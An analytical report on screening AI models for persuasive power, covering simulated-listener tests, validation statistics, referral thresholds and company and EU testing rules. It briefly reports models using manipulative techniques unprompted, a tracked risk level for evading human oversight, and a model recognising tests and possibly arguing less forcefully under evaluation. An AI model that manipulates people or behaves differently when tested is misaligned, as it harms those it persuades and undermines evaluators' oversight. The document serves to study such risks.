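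They suggest that language models could stand in for people once someone corrects for how easily the models are persuaded. Applying the same correction to every model won't work, because the errors vary too much. Every model had a higher success rate with the simulated voter than with people, but the gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points for o4-mini to 46 for GPT-4o. Subtracting the average gap from every score would leave GPT-4o's score far too high and o4-mini's far too low.

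The human success rates can also include chance changes in people's answers. The paper describes no control group, and the model always argued against the participant's starting view, so someone who answers 2 the first time and 3 the second for no particular reason counts as a success. This affects every model in much the same way, so it should distort the ranking less than it distorts the percentages.

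The average shifts in the same results are harder to use because they probably cover only the conversations that succeeded. If so, they leave out most of the difference between a model that usually persuades people and one that rarely does. Qwen 2.5 72B moved 41.1% of people toward its position, with a reported average shift of 1.83 points and a standard deviation of 1.42. If the other 58.9% didn't move or moved away, an average of 1.83 across everyone would require a standard deviation of at least 2.2.

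#### The 2026 edition

In February 2026, the laboratory published a new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that covered ten newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The laboratory tested these models only on simulated voters and summarised the earlier human experiment. All ten scored above 60% on both tests, so a screen with its threshold at the warning line would have referred all of them for election studies.

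The two tests also identified different models as the most persuasive. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing a voter's opinion, about 82%, but the highest in the support-or-oppose test, 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate at reversing opinions, about 99%, but came seventh in the other test with 77%. The researchers conclude that current reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones. That may be true, and human experiments comparing models with expert persuaders also suggest it, but the Shanghai results can't show it without new human data.

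Another experiment in the new edition shows how much the scores depend on the listener's training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 9,566 records of human behaviour and then rewarded it for resisting persuasion. The average shift that eight persuaders produced fell from about 3.3 points to 1.3. Their ranking also changed, with o4-mini moving from least persuasive to third most persuasive. The trained listener may be closer to a stubborn human than the original, but the researchers rewarded it for holding its position rather than for changing its mind when a person would.

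### Evidence that people are predictable

Some low-cost methods can predict how people react. The clearest case is the reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to choose among draft replies. It made open models more persuasive, so it must have predicted people's reactions to some extent. But the experiment tested its ability to choose the best of several replies from one model, which is a different task from choosing the most persuasive of several models.

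#### Tracing beliefs through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, published in June 2026, people rated their belief after every message as well as at the start and end of the conversation. The researchers grouped 84 conversations by pattern. In 44 of them, people hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's side on a 100-point scale. In the other 40, people ended about 44 points closer, so almost nobody's change was near the average for both groups combined. Most of the movement in the second group came early, and people partly retreated later.

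The researchers then built a simulated listener with explicit beliefs. For a claim such as "social media are making people stupid", they drew up a small network of related beliefs, for example that short videos reduce attention span, with probabilities that link them to the claim. The listener handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and notes which beliefs each one bears on.
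2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network to the main claim.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

An ordinary simulated listener has no such record and simply states a new opinion when asked.

In one of two checks of the listener against people, the researchers had a language model read conversations and rate how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. The network-based listener scored 81, about the same as real people at 80, while an ordinary listener scored 65. This is encouraging, but a conversation that looks human to a language model can still end differently than it would with a person.

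The other check is closer to what an evaluator needs. The researchers surveyed 76 people about one claim and several related beliefs, then tried to forecast each person's beliefs after the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network-based simulated listener had an average error of 0.143. Forecasting with the answers of another real person who had similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The simulated listener was therefore about as accurate as a similar person's answers, which is the best result of its kind so far.

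But the ordinary listener's error was 0.145, so this check barely separates the two. They differ much more in how they respond to the naive persuader, which only repeats that the claim is true or that it is false. In a contest with five leading models, the naive persuader came second of six with the ordinary listener and last with the network-based one.

A listener that forecasts individuals well may still rank persuaders poorly. GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, so the errors measure how well a listener captures differences between people, not between models. The network-based listener also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro much lower than the ordinary one did. The researchers would have needed to have several of the models argue with people to find out which listener was right.

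The network-based listener is still a better candidate for a screen, because a listener that bare repetition can persuade is plainly a poor model of people. It takes more work to prepare, since each new claim needs its own network. The researchers built 27. They call the forecasting result a pilot and say much more human data is needed.

### Too few models to validate on

Suppose an evaluator did compare a screen with human experiments and found a correlation of 0.7. How much confidence that deserves depends on the number of models, because each model supplies only one pair of scores, however many people talked to it. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians first convert it to

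z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3). They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the two ends back. With r = 0.7, z is 0.867. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so z could be anywhere from −0.11 to 1.85, and the correlation anywhere from −0.11 to 0.95.

| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
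| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 19 | 0.36 to 0.88 |
| 41 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 130 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven frontier models on people, and the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19. A researcher who ran a low-cost test on the seven models and found a correlation of 0.7 between its scores and the effects on people could not rule out that the test was useless. The same correlation across the 19 models would show that the test was better than guessing, but not whether it was mediocre or very good.

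These intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so testing two versions of Claude gives an evaluator less information than testing one Claude model and one Llama model.

The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator includes. A screen can reach a correlation of 0.7 mostly by ranking small, weak models below large ones. Among models whose screen scores vary half as much, the correlation would be only about 0.44, if the relationship between scores and effects stayed the same. Evaluators need the screen most for the newest models, which often have similar scores, so a validation study that includes many weak models will overstate how well the screen works in use.

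Noise in the human experiments, by contrast, makes a screen look less accurate than it is. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across models, and an experiment measures each one with a standard error of 1 point. Even a screen that predicted the true effects perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.83 with the measured effects. An evaluator should therefore check how precise the human results were before rejecting a screen for a low correlation.

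A good correlation would still apply only to the kind of persuasion tested in the human experiment. Given the differences between studies that Hölbling and colleagues found, a screening test that predicts the effect of a political conversation may be useless for health advice or single text messages, so each use needs its own validation.

A proper study to validate the screen is affordable if it measures effects on opinions rather than votes. With 41 models, 1,000 people per model, one shared control group and the $5 per participant assumed above, it would cost about $210,000, just over half the cost of testing a single model's effect on votes. Validating the screen against votes for all 41 models, with 39,200 people in each group, would cost about $8.2 million.

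## Choosing the score that triggers a costly study

However well a screen predicts effects on people, the evaluator must decide what score justifies the cost of a confirmatory study. The evaluator will spend money studying harmless models if the threshold is too low, and will miss models with large effects if it is too high.

### The referral rule

Suppose a confirmatory study costs C, and discovering that a model is high-effect allows the evaluator to prevent harm worth B. If the model has a probability p of being high-effect, the study prevents p × B of harm on average. The evaluator should refer the model when

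p × B > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ B. If the study costs $300,000 and B is $6 million, the cut-off is 5%. Of the models right at the cut-off, 19 in 20 turn out not to be high-effect, but the one that is high-effect justifies the cost of all 20 studies.

B is the harm the study prevents, which can be much less than the harm the model does. If a company would release the model whatever the study found, B is zero. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* makes the same point about malaria tests. Because a test costs money, a clinician should use it only if the result could change the treatment. Similarly, if a company releases a model in October and the study ends in December, the study can't prevent harm to a November election.

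The rule needs a probability, but the screen produces a score. To convert one into the other, the evaluator has to know how common high-effect models are and how each group tends to score. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 10% of models are high-effect and that their scores on Heron's screen average 61.4%, while other models average 50.8%. Both groups have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a model with score s, Bayes' rule then gives

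ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) + ((61.4 − 50.8) ÷ 5²) × (s − 56.1)

where 56.1 is the midpoint between the two averages. Setting p to 5% gives a threshold of 54.3%, close to the 55% that Heron's evaluator chose. Heron's own score of 62% gives a p of about 58%.

With these figures, a threshold of 55% has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A higher threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described this trade-off for medical tests that produce a continuous score, and argued that the best cut-off depends on which costs the doctor is trying to limit.

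Much of this reasoning comes from hiring and medicine. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser derived equations for selecting people in two stages when testing costs money. *A Computer Program for the Two Stage Sequential Selection Problem* (Barone and Rock, 1968) describes a program that automates the calculation. It finds two cut-offs for the first test, and the employer accepts people above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and gives a second test only to those in between. Pauker and Kassirer derived similar cut-offs for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Under their rule, a doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold.

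### When the confirmatory study can be wrong

The simple rule assumes that the study always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it detects 80% of high-effect models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Suppose also that restricting a harmless model costs L, here $5 million in lost revenue and lost usefulness. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general formula for medical tests. Applied here, the evaluator should refer a model when

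0.8 × p × B − 0.05 × (1 − p) × L > C

The first term is the harm that the study prevents on average, and the second is the average cost of its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p > (C + 0.05 × L) ÷ (0.8 × B + 0.05 × L) = 550,000 ÷ 5,050,000

or about 11%. The cut-off has more than doubled from 5%, and the threshold on Heron's screen rises from 54.3% to 56.3%. A less reliable study is worth less, so the evaluator should order fewer of them.

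The same figures give an upper cut-off of about 75%, which corresponds to Pauker and Kassirer's test-treatment threshold. Above it, the evaluator should restrict the model without a study, because the chance of correctly clearing the model is too small to justify the cost of the study and the risk of clearing it by mistake. Heron's 58% lies between the two cut-offs, so it is worth studying.

### An example with 40 models

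In another invented example, an evaluator has 40 models to test. The screen costs $2,000 per model and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A confirmatory study costs $300,000. The table shows the average results in two cases, one with 4 high-effect models and one with 28.

| | 4 high-effect models | 28 high-effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 3.6 | 25.2 |
| Unneeded studies | 7.2 | 2.4 |
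| Total referred | 10.8 | 27.6 |
| High-effect models missed | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Cost with the screen | $3.3 million | $8.4 million |
| Cost of studying all 40 | $12 million | $12 million |
| Saving | 72% | 30% |

A screen saves money only on the models it exempts from a study, so when most models are persuasive, it saves less and misses more persuasive models. At $6 million each, the 0.4 missed models in the first case cost $2.4 million, much less than the $8.7 million saved. In the second case, the 2.8 missed models cost $16.8 million, and the screen saves only $3.6 million. If the studies are reliable, it would be better in the second case to skip the screen and study all 40 models.

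The referral rule leads to the same conclusion. When 28 of the 40 models are high-effect, a model that passes the screen still has a 23% chance of being high-effect (2.8 out of 12.4), which is above the 5% cut-off. On average, that chance reaches 5% when about 12 of the models are high-effect.

With the fallible study described above, the priorities reverse in the second case, where a referred model has a 91% chance of being high-effect. That is above the upper cut-off of 75%, so the evaluator should restrict the high scorers immediately and spend the study money on the low scorers. Frontier models may be closer to this case than to the first, since all four commercial models in the 2025 comparison by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were high-effect.

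Running the cheap screen before the study saves money. Böttcher and Felder show that if a model must fail both tests before the evaluator restricts it, the order of the tests affects only the cost, not what the evaluator learns. In the first case, starting with the screen costs an average of $83,000 per model, while starting with the study would cost just over $300,000.

The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If so, a screen that detects 90% of high-effect models and a study that detects 80% together detect 72%. But if the screen and the study use the same prompt, they could miss the same models. If that prompt makes a model argue badly, both tests will underestimate the model's effect, and the study will be less likely to correct the screen's errors.

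### Measurement error and safety margins

Heron's score came from 200 conversations, so chance affects it. For a model with a long-run success rate of 55%, the standard error of the score is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. A model with a long-run rate of 57% would score below 55%, and so pass, about a quarter of the time.

One remedy is to add a safety margin by setting the threshold below the score that worries the evaluator. To have only a 5% chance of passing a model whose long-run rate is 55%, the evaluator would lower the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, to about 49%. In the example with 4 high-effect models, this would raise the average number of referrals from 10.8 to about 26 and add $4.7 million in study costs.

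Running more conversations is far cheaper. At one cent per call and ten calls per conversation, another 1,800 conversations per model would cost $180 and cut the standard error to 1.1 points. If other variation in scores stayed the same, sensitivity at the 55% threshold would rise from 90% to 96% and specificity from 80% to 87%. The evaluator would miss fewer high-effect models and order about two fewer studies.

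A margin makes more sense for errors that extra conversations can't reduce. For example, the listener may be unlike real people, or the prompt may suit one model better than another. Someone may also make the model more persuasive after its release. A reward model raised the small Llama model's effect by about 3 points, so an evaluator who expects users to do the same could treat any released model with a 1-point effect as if it could reach 4 points.

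Adding a margin to the referral rule can also count the same risk twice. The 5% cut-off is already cautious because it refers even models that are probably harmless. If the evaluator's estimate of p allows for noise in the score, a further margin for noise leads to studies that cost more than the harm they prevent.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as 55% on Heron's screen, is easy to announce in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds while they design a test rather than debate them during the evaluation. Otherwise, a company whose model has just scored 57% has an obvious reason to argue for a threshold of 60%.

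A fixed threshold becomes outdated as models improve and more of them are high-effect. When 10% of models are high-effect, a model that scores 55% on Heron's screen has a 6.5% chance of being one of them. If 70% are high-effect and each group's scores stay the same, that chance rises to 59%. The threshold that matches the 5% cut-off falls from 54.3% to about 47%, which is below the harmless models' average score. The evaluator would then refer about 37 of 40 models, so the screen would hardly be worth running. Böttcher and Felder note that tests may need periodic recalibration. An evaluator can use the results of new confirmatory studies to do this.

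#### Comparing with the last model studied

An evaluator could instead refer a model only if it scores well above the last model given a confirmatory study. Suppose that model scored 60% and the study found a small effect. A new version that scores 61% probably doesn't need its own study, but one that scores 66% might. If the study found a large effect, a similar score is a reason to restrict the new model rather than exempt it.

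The evaluator has to compare each new model with the last model studied, not the last one screened. If the required gap is 3 points, models scoring 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% would never trigger a study if the evaluator compared each with the one before. If the 60% model was the last one studied, comparing each later model with it would trigger a study at 64%.

This method also assumes that models with similar scores have similar effects. In the Shanghai laboratory's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally persuasive with the simulated voter, but Claude was much more persuasive with people. An evaluator who had studied GPT-4o first could have wrongly exempted Claude from an election study.

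A related approach compares a model with the best models available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. This definition adjusts automatically as the field advances, but using it to trigger persuasion studies would exclude a model once enough rivals had overtaken it, even if the model was as persuasive as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns about proxies such as the amount of computation used in pre-training, which early regulations used to decide which models they covered.

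#### Comparing with people or advertisements

A third option is to ask whether a model is more persuasive than an existing method. This comparison has a clear link to harm, because a campaign that can already buy equally effective ads gains less from a chatbot.

The results of comparing models with political ads changed quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 30-to-60-second campaign ads across three policies. An evaluator who referred models for election studies only if they beat ads would have referred neither. But all four models that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 beat the immigration ad. The researchers left ads out of their November experiment, partly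 because the older models had already beaten them.

Better models may explain only part of the change. The earlier chatbots followed instructions modelled on door-to-door canvassing and wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation, compared with 614 in August. Either way, the threshold soon went from referring no models to referring all of them, so it no longer helped an evaluator choose among them.

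A comparison with ads is also hard to use in a screen, because the simulated listener would have to respond to an ad as people do, and nobody has shown that it does. The comparison is more useful for deciding how large an effect on people should count as high.

### Why B is so uncertain for elections

An evaluator can get a quote for C but has to estimate B from several uncertain quantities. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the margin in a statewide race by 0.11 points, as in the earlier example. If one race in 200 is close enough for that to change the winner, and changing the winner does $1.2 billion of harm, the average harm per race is $6 million. B equals $6 million only if the study would lead the company to prevent all of that harm. The one-in-200 and $1.2 billion figures are invented, and there is no accepted way to put a price on the wrong candidate taking office.

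Even the part researchers can measure is uncertain. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports estimates from 12 academics and campaign practitioners of how much of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median estimate was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. If the $6 million assumes 14%, B would be about $430,000 at the lowest estimate and $26 million at the highest. The corresponding cut-offs for p would be 70% and 1.2%.

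B also depends on what a campaign could do without the model. In their cost comparison, the researchers assumed that ads keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world while chatbots keep all of theirs. If they had used the median answer for ads, an ad campaign would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far below their lowest estimate of $48 for chatbots. They acknowledge that these assumptions could overstate how well chatbots do. If ads are that much cheaper, restricting a chatbot prevents less harm, because the campaign can buy ads instead.

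The next table shows what happens on Heron's screen when B is ten times larger or smaller. It uses the simple rule and assumes 40 models, 4 of which are high-effect.

| B | Cut-off for p | Threshold score | Models referred | High-effect models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 50% | 61.3% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| $6 million | 5% | 54.3% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| $60 million | 0.5% | 48.8% | 27.6 | 0.02 |

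Models that score above 61.3% get a study in all three cases, and models that score below 48.8% don't get one in any of them. About 25 of the 40 models score in between, so whether they get a study depends on B. For these models, whether B is $600,000 or $60 million matters more than a modest improvement in the screen.

An evaluator who can't choose between the three values of B should use their average rather than the middle value, because the harm prevented is proportional to B. If the three are equally likely, the average is $22.2 million, which gives a cut-off of about 1.4% and a threshold of about 51%. Uncertainty about B is therefore a reason to refer more models, as long as the high values are realistic.

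B may also rise with the score. *The threshold model revisited* notes that the classic version of Pauker and Kassirer's model treats the probability of disease and the value of treatment as independent. The equivalent quantities probably aren't independent for persuasion, because a model with a very high score may have a larger effect as well as a better chance of being high-effect. Suppose two models each have a 4% chance of being high-effect, but the second would do three times as much harm if it were high-effect. Studying the first prevents $240,000 of harm on average, which is less than the study costs, while studying the second prevents $720,000, which is enough that the evaluator should refer it.

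### Who pays for each mistake

The company usually pays for an unneeded study and often has to delay its release. Voters and candidates suffer most of the harm from a missed model. If a company sets its own threshold and expects to suffer only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, its private B is $600,000 when the public's is $6 million. The best threshold for the company is then 61.3% instead of 54.3%, and it would miss 2 of the 4 high-effect models instead of 0.3. A regulator that orders studies but doesn't pay for them has an incentive to set the threshold too low.

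People may also misjudge the threshold when they have no financial stake in it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat a patient for suspected tuberculosis. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at a 2% to 3% chance that the patient has tuberculosis, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to a death from untreated disease.

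Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, call these feelings regret of commission and regret of omission. In their formula for purely intuitive decisions, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + regret of omission ÷ regret of commission). A doctor who would regret both mistakes equally has a threshold of 50%, even if the medical evidence supports one of 3%.

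Evaluators of AI models could easily make the same error, because a company will complain immediately if its harmless model is delayed, while a harmful model that they miss may never be discovered. They could guard against this by publishing the value of B that their threshold implies. At Heron's 55% threshold, p is 6.5%, so an evaluator using a $300,000 study is acting as if B were about $4.6 million. Voters and candidates could then say whether they think that value is too low.

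## Staged testing in company frameworks and regulation

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union have each published rules on how to test AI models and what to do about a worrying result. None requires a study of votes or election results. Google DeepMind comes closest, because it measures how much its models change the opinions of real people.

### Google DeepMind's stages

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) is the company's plan for severe risks from its most capable models. It relies on "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. They cover cyberattacks, AI research, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) added in September 2025.

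A model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause more expected harm, on a severe scale, than there would be without generative AI. The framework gives no numbers for "substantially" or "severe" and doesn't name the contexts. It describes the level as exploratory and says it may change a lot.

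An election could be one of these contexts, but a model that could swing a race for mayor might not cause severe enough harm to count. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover CBRN threats and the risk of a model escaping human control, but not manipulation.

The tests a model gets depend on whether it is new or an update:

1. A new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first release outside the company. The only exception is for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers.
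2. An updated version first gets a check for material capability change, which draws on its origins, its size, the media it handles and its scores on general ability tests.
3. If the update looks more capable, the company may run light versions of its manipulation and other risk tests, including automated ones, to confirm that the update is still below the critical level.
4. If the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks, the update gets the full assessment too.
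5. The full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific dangers. The company compares the results with an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level.

A model that reaches no critical or tracked level can go on sale. If a model reaches the alert threshold, internal and external experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company writes a response plan. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards and a safety case, which is a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve its release, and can consider whether rivals already sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

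So only updates go through a screen, which starts by testing general ability rather than persuasion. The evidence for that choice is mixed. In the Shanghai laboratory's experiment, a knowledge test predicted success at persuading people better than a simulated voter did. But the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested differed by about 3 points in persuasive effect. General tests would probably detect a jump between generations of models, but they could miss an update that further training had made more persuasive without making it more knowledgeable.

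### What happens at an alert threshold

No Gemini model had reached the alert threshold for manipulation by February 2026, so the clearest example of the later stages comes from hacking. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. That put it above the alert threshold, but it completed none of the 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Google DeepMind concluded the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place.

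For biological weapons, the company also considered early results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which some novices had help from language models and others had only the internet. The equivalent for elections would be a field experiment on voters.

The company can also respond to a crossed threshold by changing it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be sensible if the old threshold was too low. But it lets the company choose the threshold after seeing the score, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* advises against.

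A revision of the framework can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the old rules, but Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach it under the revised ones. Google DeepMind describes the revised rules as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but outsiders can't judge it without the old and new values.

### The decision on Gemini 3 Pro

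Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in two ways before its release in November 2025. An automated test counted manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated users and in transcripts from a human study. The human study compared the model with one-sided information cards, as in the larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. It measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition among 610 participants in the UK, but included no questions about votes.

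The company based its decision mainly on the human study because the critical level concerns what a misused model can achieve rather than how often it tries. The company ran both the automated test and the human study and doesn't describe either as a condition for the other, so the automated test wasn't a screen in this case.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. It was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached this critical level or any of the others, so it judged the model acceptable to release.

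The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that persuasion hadn't increased. The published results compare 421 people who talked to a model under manipulative instructions with 189 who read the cards. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the gap between the models would have to be about 10 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming half of people show the outcome. If the 421 were split between the two models, the gap would have to be about 14 points.

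Outside testers sent an earlier, similar version of the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. These results are evidence of what the model will write, but they don't measure its effect on readers.

#### An unpublished threshold

Google DeepMind doesn't give a value for its manipulation alert threshold, either in the framework or in its manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. The framework says such thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test results, so there may not be a single number. The Shanghai laboratory's 60% warning line is a poor guide to effects on people, but readers can check which models cross it.

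Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a non-AI baseline, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the threshold. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the number of people who show the outcome divided by the number who don't. Readers can't convert the 3.6 into a number of people persuaded unless they also know what share of the baseline group changed their minds. If 20% of that group did, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked to the model did, a gain of 27 percentage points. If only 5% did, it would mean about 16%, a gain of 11 points.

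The model card also explains why the company sets alert thresholds below the critical level. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It also tests early if it detects a large jump in capability. This "safety buffer" works if persuasiveness rises gradually or if general tests reveal any sudden increase. A new prompt or a reward model can raise persuasiveness suddenly, without general tests revealing it, so the buffer also depends on how hard the testers try to make the model persuasive.

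#### Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including a section on independent outside testing. Its executive summary, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company can't rule out that, without safeguards, the model would approach three levels: the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological threats, and a tracked level for stealth, the ability to evade human oversight. Manipulation isn't among them, but that doesn't establish how persuasive Argon is or whether it reached the manipulation alert threshold, which is lower than the critical level.

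thezvi also reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, though the evidence on how much this affects results is mixed. This matters for cheap persuasion tests, because a model that recognises a simulated listener might argue less forcefully than it would with a person. On the company's growing use of overall judgement in place of fixed rules, the same review argues that it works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe.

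Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after making Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. A study that checks whether changes in opinion last a month would still be running when the next model came out. At that pace, a company needs a quick way to decide which versions are different enough to study again.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out two-stage testing more explicitly than Google DeepMind's framework does. In the April 2025 version, the first stage consists of scalable evaluations, mostly automated tests that the company can run on many models. Each has an indicator threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The second stage is a deep dive, which can include testing by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

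After a high score, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can decide that the model has reached the dangerous level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't apply these stages to persuasion. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which that version allowed release. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion as a tracked category.

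OpenAI now reserves the framework for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

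A changed election result doesn't fit that definition of severity well, since much of the harm isn't death or economic damage. But the alternatives OpenAI chose, a ban on campaigning and investigations of misuse, don't measure how persuasive a model is before release. The ban applies to what customers do with a model, and an investigation usually starts after someone has misused it. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibit campaigning, lobbying and election interference, so the company treats electoral persuasion as a question of permitted use and has no persuasion score that would trigger a larger study.

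### Anthropic

Anthropic also handles election influence mainly outside its framework for catastrophic risks. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion, so a high persuasion score didn't trigger anything under them.

In June 2024, Anthropic described a separate process for elections that begins with in-depth testing by outside experts, whereas a screen begins with low-cost tests. The experts check whether the model gives wrong information about voting or helps users break the company's rules. Anthropic then turns their findings into automated tests that it can run on many prompts and reuse on new models. If a model does badly, the company can change the model's instructions, its training or the usage rules, then test it again.

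Starting with experts makes the automated tests more relevant, because they cover failures that someone has found. The tests can also catch a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date, which a persuasion test would miss. But they check what the model writes, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so a model could pass them all and still be very persuasive with accurate arguments.

Anthropic dropped the general ban on campaign content from its usage policy in September 2025, but the policy still bans deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for campaigns.

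### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under its own framework, xAI tests for manipulation with a codeword game.

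That chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for such models, alongside CBRN threats, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and it mentions harm to democratic processes. OpenAI therefore still has to assess manipulation for the models it offers in Europe, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

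Before release, a signatory must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art" and elicit the model's capabilities as well as a realistic misuser could. The methods can include question sets, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, simulations, and experiments on how much a model helps people. The Code doesn't specify which method a company must use for manipulation, so it doesn't clearly require an experiment on people, let alone on voters. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.

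Between full assessments, a company can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it has set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. It can also do without independent outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and can't find any, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. To meet that standard, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no other known feature that increases the risk.

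The "similarly safe" rule is a relative threshold, like the one that compares Heron with the last model studied, and has the same weakness. Automated persuasion tests often give different answers about which of two models is more persuasive, so a company's choice of benchmark could determine whether its model needs outside evaluation.

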